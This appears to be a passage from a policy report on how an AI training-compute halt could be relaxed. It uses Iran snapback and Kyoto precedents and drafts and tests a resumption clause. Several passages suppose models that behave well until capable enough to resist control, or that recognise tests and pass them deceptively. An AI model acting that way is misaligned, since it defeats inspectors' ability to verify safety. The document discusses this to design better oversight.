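But 95% is hard to achieve. Inspectors must notice the danger, the parties must act on the warning, and their action must remove the danger. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, all three succeed only 94% of the time. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal focused on the second step, trying to make the parties' response as automatic as possible.

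### How the Iran deal lifted sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, and keep less than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes the deal as an annex, set out the stages for carrying it out.

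| Stage | Trigger | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 2015 | 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal | Commitments take effect |
| Implementation Day, January 2016 | Inspectors report that Iran has taken the listed nuclear steps | UN sanctions resolutions end; the EU and the United States lift economic sanctions |
| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Eight years after Adoption Day, or the inspectors' broader conclusion about Iran, if earlier | The EU ends further sanctions; the US government asks Congress to repeal its own |
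| Termination Day, October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old sanctions have returned | The Council closes the matter |

Implementation Day worked like the suspension of sanctions on Libya, because the inspectors' report triggered sanctions relief without another vote. The United States at first only stopped applying its sanctions, and was to seek repeal of the underlying laws eight years later. An AI agreement could similarly permit larger training runs for a trial period long before removing the treaty's ceiling on them.

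Relief from restrictions is worth less to the side that receives it if it is easy to reverse. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal and began to reimpose sanctions, more than a year before inspectors first reported that Iran had exceeded its limits. Companies under an AI agreement would likewise hesitate to build a data centre under a raised limit that might be lowered again before they finished.

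Transition Day exposed a fault in the deal's drafting. It would come on a fixed date or when the inspectors reached their conclusion, whichever was earlier, so Iran was due further sanctions relief on that date even without the conclusion. When the date came in October 2023, Iran was well over its limits, and the Europeans kept the sanctions they were due to lift. *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Polyanskiy, 2025) sets out Russia's view that this violated the deal. The negotiators could have avoided the problem by making relief on that date depend on Iran's compliance.

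### How sanctions could return

A party that suspected a breach could take it to the Joint Commission, which included all the parties. The commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, during which a three-member advisory board could also give a non-binding opinion. The commission had five more days to consider that opinion. A complainant that was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant could notify the Security Council, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stresses that notification was optional.

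Under the text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), notification started snapback, giving the Council 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The United States, Britain or France could therefore end the relief with a veto, but Russia and China could not use a veto to keep it.

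The whole process could take 65 days if nobody extended a deadline. Snapback restored all the old UN sanctions together, whether the breach was large or small. Iran had said that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A government that used snapback over a modest breach therefore risked losing every remaining limit on Iran's programme.

### The American attempt of 2020

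On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted for it with the United States. Six days later the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, notified the Council that Iran was in breach and said that this had triggered snapback. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), 13 of the 15 members replied that the United States had lost the right to trigger snapback when it left the deal.

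The resolution gives the right to a "JCPOA participant State". Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, argues for the United States that the preceding paragraph names the participants, including the United States, and does not require that they still take part. Craft adds that the drafters inserted the word "State" to exclude the European Union, so they knew how to restrict the right when they wanted to. This is a strong argument on the wording alone. The opposing view is that a government that has left an arrangement is not a participant in any ordinary sense, and should not keep the power to end it for everyone else.

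No court or arbitrator was assigned to choose between these readings. Indonesia's ambassador, who was presiding over the Council, said that without consensus he was "not in the position to take further action", according to The Iran Primer. The Council held no vote on continuing the relief. That September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government carried on as before, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. Britain, France and Germany had also complained of Iranian breaches, so the immediate obstacle was that the United States was the country trying to restore the sanctions.

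### The European attempt of 2025

Those three countries (the E3) took their complaint to the Joint Commission in January 2020. The parties soon extended the deadline indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, and years of talks followed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In July the E3 offered to postpone snapback's expiry if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and resumed serious negotiations. On 28 August they notified the Council, starting the 30-day snapback process. They could have waited only three more weeks, because snapback was due to expire on 18 October.

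There was clear evidence that Iran had exceeded the limits. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*, passed on figures from the inspectors' May report showing that Iran had over 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to up to 60%. The inspectors had also lost track of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had made.

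Russia did not contest these figures. It argued that Iran's steps were a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and that the E3 could not invoke a deal they had broken themselves. It also said the E3 had never properly completed the dispute procedure. As Polyanskiy points out, the deal does not specify when the clock starts, which days count or how a complaint moves from one stage to the next. Russia maintained that the parties first had to fill these gaps by consensus.

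Both sides could cite the text. The resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedure first. But the deal says the notification should describe the complainant's good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The E3 described five years of such efforts. Russia's demand for consensus would have let Iran, or Russia itself, prevent the countdown from starting, defeating the purpose of a mechanism designed to avoid vetoes. Still, the indefinite extension in 2020 made it easy to dispute whether the earlier stages had ended.

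This time the Council did vote. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow time for diplomacy. They pointed out that Iran had signed a new agreement with the inspectors on 9 September. France replied that Iran had still not accounted for about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The extension also failed, by the same vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive them "null and void", and the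 Russian representative said there had been no snapback.

### Sanctions without monitors

The two sides still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) says they bind every UN member and notes that UN staff have put the sanctions lists back online. Iran, Russia and China say Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry removed the matter from the Council's agenda.

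Russia and China have been able to act on that view. The sanctions returned by default, but appointing experts to monitor them required the agreement of the Council's members, who never approved the panel the Secretary-General proposed. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that the United States will now focus on getting a chair appointed for the sanctions committee.

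Snapback has also not brought Iran back within its limits. The vetoes came about a week after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Inspectors have not been able to verify the uranium stockpile since the bombing of June 2025, and by September 2026 a war in Iran had lasted more than six months. Restoring sanctions probably came too late to solve the problem by itself, since it could not remove uranium that Iran had already enriched.

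Polyanskiy also warned that the resolution has no procedure for lifting the sanctions a second time. Iran would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A snapback clause for AI should therefore state what would allow the ceiling to rise again. It should also keep the inspectors in place throughout, and name someone who can decide within days whether a notification is valid.

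### Greece and the Kyoto Protocol

A milder method is to suspend one benefit until a country corrects a particular fault. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission allowances only if they measured their emissions reliably. The enforcement branch of the treaty's compliance committee, whose ten members served in a personal capacity, could suspend a country from trading if it failed to do so.

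Reviewers who visited Athens in April 2007 found that Greece had moved its emissions reporting to a new institution without ensuring that the new staff could do the work. The enforcement branch received the case at the end of December and suspended Greece from carbon trading on 17 April 2008. Greece submitted a plan to correct the faults, and reviewers returned that September. The branch restored Greece's access to carbon trading on 13 November.

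The branch only had to decide whether Greece's emissions figures were reliable, not whether Greece was emitting too much. Croatia's case took longer because the disagreement was about the size of its emissions allowance under the treaty. The branch suspended Croatia in November 2009 and restored its access in February 2012, after Croatia abandoned its claim. The threat of suspension had little effect on a government that didn't want to trade. Canada, which was going to miss its emissions target, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in December 2011.

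An AI agreement could copy the Greek case. A country that could not account for its chips or training runs would lose access to the higher ceiling until inspectors verified its records. This would hurt a country whose companies wanted to train larger models, and nobody would first have to prove that any model was dangerous.

The procedure would have to be much faster, though. A year passed between the reviewers' visit to Athens and the suspension, but the delay did little harm because one country's emissions change slowly. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Even under the 65-day Iranian timetable, a company could finish two such runs before the ceiling came back down. For AI, a credible complaint should freeze the disputed runs at once, before the parties argue over whether to restore the lower ceiling.

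### Raising the ceiling in steps

For example, the parties could raise training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in two tenfold increases or in four increases of about threefold each. After each increase, developers would train a model, inspectors would test it, and a limited group of customers would use it under supervision. If each round takes ten months, two increases would take 20 months and four would take 40.

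Algorithmic progress adds to the effect of each increase in the computation ceiling. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ten months of progress multiplies effective computation by about 2.5. A threefold increase in the ceiling then has the effect of a roughly eightfold one, and a tenfold increase has the effect of a 25-fold one. Parties who want each generation of models to use at most ten times the effective computation of the last should raise the ceiling no more than fourfold at a time.

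Small increases can also add up to a large risk. If each of ten increases carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%, even though each increase seemed reasonable when the parties voted on it. The parties could set a limit on the total risk at the start and count the risk of each increase against it.

The case for resuming in steps depends on problems appearing while they are still manageable. If a model is going to resist control, its first attempts may be clumsy enough for people to notice. But a misaligned model might instead behave well until it was capable enough to succeed, and clean results at the first three levels would then be weak evidence about the fourth. Either could happen, so the tests at every level should include models with planted flaws, to check that inspectors can still find them.

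Each increase could carry its own snapback, so that a complaint by either government would return the ceiling to its previous level unless both voted to keep the new one. A complaint would also restrict the complaining government's own companies, which should discourage frivolous complaints. This would be a much weaker deterrent for a country that was far behind, because it might gain more from slowing its rival than it lost.

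It would be dangerous to copy the Iranian design's protection for existing contracts. When sanctions returned, they did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed while trade was lawful, which protected businesses that had relied on the relief. If an AI agreement gave the same protection to models trained under the higher ceiling, the model that caused the alarm could stay in use after the snapback. Its developer should have to stop using it and place it under the inspectors' control, perhaps with compensation.

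### What cannot be undone

Some of the limits Iran accepted on its nuclear program under the 2015 deal were easier to reverse than others. Iran put surplus centrifuges into monitored storage and could take them out again. It also had to remove the core vessel of its unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the openings with concrete, which made the vessel unusable. Steps in AI development also differ in how easily they can be reversed, but the dangerous steps are often permanent.

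| Step | What the parties can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model in a monitored data centre | The developer can delete it while inspectors watch | Any hidden copy, and what the staff learned |
| Selling access to the model | The developer can switch it off | Harm already done, and answers that others have used to train their own models |
| Building more data centres | Owners can switch off or dismantle the chips | A quick way to restart, if the chips are only switched off |
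| Publishing a training method | Almost nothing | The knowledge of everyone who has read it |
| Releasing the model's weights | Almost nothing | Every copy that people have downloaded |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them online, and Meta could not get them back. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so the results of tests it passed before release may no longer apply.

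By the formula above, if inspectors have a 95% chance of catching and reversing a mistake with a model kept inside a monitored data centre, the cautious government can accept a p of about 2%. If the developer publishes the weights, this chance, q, falls to almost zero, and the government can accept a p of only about 0.1%. It therefore needs roughly 20 times as much assurance to allow the release of a model as to allow the training of the same model.

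Raising the training ceiling should therefore not automatically allow anyone to release the weights or publish the methods. Building data centres is an intermediate case. A government could let companies build before the ceiling rises if inspectors kept the new chips switched off, but each new data centre would shorten the time a state would need to race ahead if it left the agreement.

It is unclear what could justify the permanent steps. Finke describes two demanding options: a mathematical proof that bounds the chance of harmful output, and a complete account of the concepts inside a model that explains its output. He adds that many AI developers consider provably safe systems out of reach, and that nobody has agreed on a precise test for whether an account is complete. Until one of these options becomes practical, the parties could let developers train and use larger models under supervision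 while continuing to ban the release of the models' weights.

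## A resumption clause for an AI agreement, drafted and tested

An agreement that keeps irreversible steps banned can set faster rules for reversible ones. The clause below applies this idea to a first increase in the training ceiling. It is an illustration assembled from the earlier cases, and no government or organisation has proposed it. "The two governments" are those of the leading AI powers, presumably the United States and China.

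1. First step. The parties may raise the ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP in monitored data centres. Nobody may release the resulting models' weights, and no party has to approve any higher ceiling.
2. Criteria. The applicant must show that its tests find at least 95% of planted flaws, with 95% confidence; that inspectors can account for its large chip clusters; that its security withstands an agreed mock attack; and that operators can shut a model down within an hour. New criteria apply only to later applications.
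3. Technical body. A panel of nine experts judges the application. Each government names three, and those six choose three from other countries. If they cannot agree within 14 days, the UN Secretary-General chooses. Alternates named in advance fill any vacancy.
4. Deadline. The panel publishes its finding, its reasons and any dissent within 60 days.
5. Voting. Seven votes raise the ceiling to 10²⁵, and six raise it to 3 × 10²⁴. The increase takes effect 30 days after the finding unless both governments reject it.
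6. Default. If the panel misses its deadline or fewer than six members approve, the ceiling stays where it is. The applicant may try again with new evidence.
7. Review. Within seven days of the finding, either government may ask three arbitrators from a standing list whether the panel followed its procedure, had no conflicts of interest and answered credible evidence that a test does not work. They have 14 days to rule, and without a ruling the finding stands. They may send it back once, for up to 30 days, and the second finding takes effect at once.
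8. During a dispute. The old ceiling applies, new chips stay switched off, and inspectors stay at their posts. No government may use force or sabotage against a run that inspectors are monitoring.
9. Renewed restrictions. If either government reports a listed warning sign, all runs above the old ceiling stop. Inspectors have 72 hours to check the report. If they confirm the sign, the old ceiling returns until the panel makes a new finding, and the inspectors take control of models trained above it.
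10. Leaving. A party must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters. Four months are enough, without surrender, if the panel confirms that an outsider is preparing to exceed the ceiling, and the other parties may then leave on the same day. A suspended notice lapses.

| Element | Precedent | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Iran deal's staged relief | Limits on what models can do, which might never need relaxing |
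| Criteria | The ivory conditions | Finke's later specification |
| Technical body | The Kyoto enforcement branch, whose members served in a personal capacity | The two governments' own inspectors |
| Deadline | The time limits for nuclear test inspections | As long as the science needs |
| Voting | The Libyan trigger, and the WTO's reverse consensus | A vote in which both governments must agree |
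| Default | The whaling moratorium | Expiry unless the parties renew |
| Review | The WTO hormones case, on biased experts and the limits of review | Private talks in a joint commission |
| During a dispute | The Indus court's limits on concrete | Work continues at the owner's risk |
| Renewed restrictions | Iranian snapback | A new vote to restore the limit |
| Leaving | The Outer Space Treaty's 12 months | Finke's four months in every case |

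The voting rule would be the hardest to negotiate, because neither government could block the first step alone. A government might accept having no veto over a small increase inside monitored data centres, where inspectors can stop a run, but probably not over superintelligence. The two sizes of increase follow Cooke's whaling formula, which allowed smaller catches when the data were less precise.

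Finke suggests that, instead of using a compute ceiling, governments could restrict systems with certain capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves without human help. This limit would be tied directly to the danger, so nobody would have to decide when to raise it. But Finke concedes that nobody can yet specify levels of capability in a way that can't be gamed, which makes the ceiling more practical.

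The first criterion includes a confidence level to keep the parties from repeating the dispute over 150 kilotons. If a method finds 98 of 100 planted flaws, one government will say that 98% exceeds the required 95%. The other can reply that a method with a true rate of 95% would find at least that many about 12% of the time. That result fails under the clause, while 128 out of 130 passes. A method that misses nothing must be tested on at least 59 flawed models to pass, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

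### A tenfold increase and a 6 to 3 split

Suppose the leading state applies for the full tenfold increase. Its rival accepts that the tests work on today's models but argues that larger models will recognise the tests and behave well until testing ends.

| Day | Event | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leading state applies and hands over its tests and evidence | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | The rival files its objection | 10²⁴ |
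| 45 | Inspectors finish a blind trial, in which the tests find 128 of 130 planted flaws | 10²⁴ |
| 60 | Six experts approve and three dissent | 10²⁴, due to rise to 3 × 10²⁴ on day 90 |
| 67 | The rival asks for a review | 10²⁴ |
| 81 | The arbitrators send the finding back because the panel ignored an experiment in which a model recognised similar tests | 10²⁴ |
| 111 | After a new trial with disguised tests, the same six approve | 3 × 10²⁴ |

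The leading state gets a threefold increase instead of a tenfold one. The rival loses the vote, but its objection led to a better trial. If one of the six had changed sides after that trial, the ceiling would have stayed at 10²⁴. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, they would multiply effective computation by a further 1.4 over 111 days, for a total increase of about fourfold.

In the earlier voting model, a 6 to 3 vote that development is safe should reassure the rival more than a unanimous one. The model assumes that each expert is right 80% of the time and that one unsafe system in ten fools the whole panel. If the rival first put the chance that development is unsafe at 2%, a 6 to 3 vote lowers it to about 0.03%, while a unanimous vote lowers it only to 1.5%. This is because a system that fooled the panel would have won all nine votes, so dissent is a sign that the panel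 wasn't fooled.

This result assumes that members dissent honestly. Suppose instead that each government's three nominees always vote for its interests. The three neutral members then decide the outcome, and they unanimously approve 51% of safe systems and 11% of unsafe ones. A 6 to 3 vote would leave the risk at about 0.4%, more than ten times as high as with honest dissent, so it matters who dissented. If one of the rival's own nominees approved the increase and one neutral expert opposed it, national loyalty is a poor explanation of the vote.

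The model also leaves out the dissenters' argument that larger models recognise the tests. If the dissenters are right, the six experts have all made the same mistake, and counting their votes separately overstates the evidence. The clause therefore lets arbitrators demand an answer to a specific experiment, even though it does not let them decide whether the model is safe.

### The same dispute under the MIRI draft

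Under the MIRI draft, the rival can veto the increase on the first day without giving a reason. The experts' vote might embarrass the rival but would have no legal effect. The ceiling would still be 10²⁴ on day 111 and would stay there as long as the rival refused.

The leading state would have two other routes. Scher and colleagues let the technical body authorise exceptions, even above the ceiling, for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, but the rival can veto these too. All parties are also invited to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot amend the agreement without the council's consensus.

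The draft does contain a small resumption rule. If monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause the run "until it deems it safe" to proceed. The draft sets no criteria or deadlines for that judgement. A company whose run was paused might not know what to fix, so the criteria and the 60-day limit in the illustrative clause would be useful here too.

Supporters of the draft can fairly say that its purpose is to give the rival a veto. If a mistaken resumption could kill everyone, the rival should not have to accept that risk because six people voted for it. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades, in which case the delay from a refusal on day 1 would be short compared with the halt itself. The veto is much harder to defend if the rival privately agrees that the increase is safe.

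### The same dispute under Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

The model for this is the 1985 ozone treaty, which committed governments mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the limits first, and the parties use the halt to learn how it affects safety research. The parties approve the conditions themselves because some fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions too lax or too strict.

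If the leading state applied in the second year, there would probably be no conditions to judge its application against. The 6 to 3 split might be over what the organisation should propose, and the ceiling would not move on day 111. By waiting about three more years and rejecting both the conditions and the extension, the leading state could end the whole ceiling. If it applied two months before the end of the fifth year, it would have to wait only those two months. The length of the halt therefore depends on when the disagreement arises.

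The leading state could also try to leave the agreement on four months' notice, which would take only about ten days longer than the full procedure in the illustrative clause. Finke includes the right to leave mainly to deal with countries outside the agreement, and would drop it if none of them could develop frontier AI. The right is not meant for a state that has lost a vote about a compute ceiling, but the departing state would judge for itself whether its reason qualified.

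The great advantage of Finke's approach is that negotiators don't have to write criteria before they know enough. The two approaches can be combined. The parties could agree on criteria for the first step now, because it is small, and give a new organisation five years to propose criteria for the next one. If they rejected its proposals, the ceiling would stay at 10²⁵ instead of disappearing. Finke also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and which methods look promising, and asking companies to adapt their own release conditions into ones that would be sufficient for an agreement. Both would give the organisation a starting point for its proposals.

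### How long decisions have taken

The last column of the table shows the factor by which algorithmic progress would multiply effective computation during each decision, assuming the historical rate of threefold a year.

| Decision | Time taken | Growth in effective computation |
|---|---|---|
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran after notification | 30 days | 1.1 times |
| First sanctions relief for Iran after Adoption Day | 3 months | 1.3 times |
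| Illustrative clause | 90 to 111 days | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Greece's return to carbon trading after suspension | 7 months | 1.9 times |
| Suspension of sanctions on Libya after the 1998 resolution | 7 months | 1.9 times |
| First ivory sale, from approval to clearance | 20 months | 6 times |
| WTO ruling on biotech approvals | 3 years | 27 times |
| World Court ruling on Antarctic whaling | 4 years | 80 times |
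| Soviet agreement to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar | 6 years | 700 times |
| Second ivory sale, from approval to auction | 6 years | 700 times |
| Talks on whaling inspection | 12 years, without agreement | Too long to extrapolate |
| Whaling moratorium | 44 years so far | Too long to extrapolate |

A halt that restricted research should slow this growth, and the figures for six years are little more than a warning. Even so, a government that waited four years for a judgment would receive it after the technology had changed greatly. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

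In the quickest cases, the parties had agreed in advance on what would happen and who would trigger it. The slow cases left the main question open or gave someone a reason to delay. But the quick decisions were also simpler. An official could see that two suspects had landed in the Netherlands, whereas the panel must judge how a model will behave.

Sixty days may therefore be too short. METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report in October, even though the review was lightweight and included no tests of its own. The panel would also have to run a blind trial. If it regularly missed the deadline, a shortage of staff would prolong the halt under the default. Drafters could allow one 30-day extension, which would bring the longest case to 141 days and the growth in effective computation to about 1.5 times.

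### Trying to break the clause

A government would have few ways to stall during the first step. If it left its panel seats empty, alternates would take them, and if the arbitrators did not rule, the finding would stand. It could still stall above 10²⁵, where both governments must agree. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would not give China a reason to vote for later increases that widened the gap. The parties would therefore probably still have to share the benefits.

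Captured experts would do more damage. If three of the nine approved everything, the chance of six votes for an unsafe system would rise from 0.3% to about 10%, even without a flaw that fooled everyone. If three refused everything, a safe system would get six votes only 26% of the time. Requiring seven votes for any increase would protect better against experts who approve everything, but three who refuse everything would then block every application. Letting each government strike some of the other's nominees would help a little. Paying the experts well and barring them from working for an AI company for some years afterwards would help more.

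The panel could still approve an unsafe system. The cautious government considers a mistaken resumption 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken hold. If a 6 to 3 vote leaves a 0.4% risk that the system is unsafe, that government should still accept the increase if inspectors have at least a 77% chance of catching and reversing a mistake in time. That chance seems achievable for a model inside a monitored data centre, though nobody has measured it.

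The increase might also have a larger effect than the panel intended. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. If a similar invention arrived just after the finding, a threefold increase would have the same effect as a more than twentyfold increase without it. The MIRI draft lets monitored runs use only techniques from an approved list. The clause should copy that rule and limit each finding to the techniques the panel examined.

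The warning signs could be the ones Wagman proposes for the United States and China. Inspectors would have to confirm that a sign was present, but would not have to prove its cause. A rival could abuse this with false reports, each stopping the leading state's runs for up to three days. A limit of three unconfirmed reports a year would cap the loss at nine days. A real incident caused on purpose would be harder to deal with, because inspectors would correctly confirm it. The panel would then need to make a new finding quickly.

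Fixed criteria protect the applicant from having the test changed after data collection has begun, as happened to the driftnet fleets. But models may learn to pass a published test. Arbitrators can send back a finding if the panel ignored evidence of this, though a rival without access to the model would struggle to produce that evidence. The panel should therefore let the rival's inspectors design some of the trials and keep the details secret until the trials are over.

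The clause is no stronger than any other treaty against a great power determined to leave. Its speed may help a little, because a frustrated applicant would get an answer in less than four months, long before a 12-month withdrawal notice ran out. The losing rival could not stop the run by leaving, so it would do better to stay and watch for warning signs, which is one reason to let either government report them.

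### Versions for one country or a group of companies

A national law could use most of the clause. Parliament could set the criteria, give a regulator the panel's task and let the courts check whether the regulator followed its procedure. No foreign government could block an increase in the ceiling. But a later parliament could repeal the law, and the regulator would answer to a government that might want its own companies to beat foreign competitors. The law would also leave foreign developers free to continue, so its supporters would soon face demands to raise the ceiling regardless of the evidence.

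A single company can adopt the criteria, the outside panel and the deadline immediately. Existing promises are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's policy on pausing at 25%. The company had promised "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and, as a last resort, to withdraw a model from the market, but it had not explained what would trigger a pause or how it would carry one out. If a company published its triggers and its conditions for resuming, outsiders could at least see when it had broken its word.

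An agreement among companies would deal with competition better, but it risks violating antitrust law. American courts usually treat a plain agreement between rivals to restrict output as illegal. They judge other cooperation by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

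AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", suspecting that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Congress has been more receptive at times. Gold (2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

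Some of this work may not need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case.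 Professional engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought it endangered the public, and the court rejected that defence.

These objections apply much more to some parts of the clause than to others. Companies could probably develop a shared test through a standards body, as one of the Chamber's specialists suggests, with each company deciding alone whether to pause. But they should not vote on when a competitor may resume, because the vote would carry legal risk and every voter would profit from a refusal. A public body should make that decision, and it could also bind companies that never joined the agreement.

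### Objections to halting, and to promising an end

People who oppose any halt can reject the clause whatever its terms. They think a halt would give up medicines and growth for a danger that may never appear, and a 111-day procedure doesn't answer their objection because they see no reason to ask permission. Scher and colleagues accept many of the costs. Their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks during inspections and give up the American lead. Governments could also misuse its controls on chips and researchers.

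They reply that racing is worse, even for someone worried mainly about state power, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good argument against unregulated development, but it doesn't show that a halt is the only remedy. The clause can at most limit how long a mistaken hold lasts, and only up to 10²⁵ FLOP, because either government could keep the ceiling there for decades.

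Others object to any promise to resume. Finke cites the view that some levels of AI capability should never be built, which implies an agreement with no relaxation condition. An agreement can run indefinitely, as the UN Charter does. These objectors expect companies to treat a list of criteria as a target and spend heavily to meet its wording while the danger remains. Each approved step would also create investors and customers who want another. The whaling states complained for decades about a promise that other states did not think they had made, which is a further reason to promise as little as possible.

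The clause only partly answers this objection. It provides a procedure for one increase and obliges nobody to approve another. That would not reassure someone who thinks 10²⁵ is already too high, and there would be real pressure to keep raising the ceiling. But governments may refuse to sign a halt they can never lift, and companies will look for ways around a ceiling whether or not there are criteria for raising it. Those who want a permanent ban on superintelligence could ask for one in a separate article, which the panel would have no power to relax.
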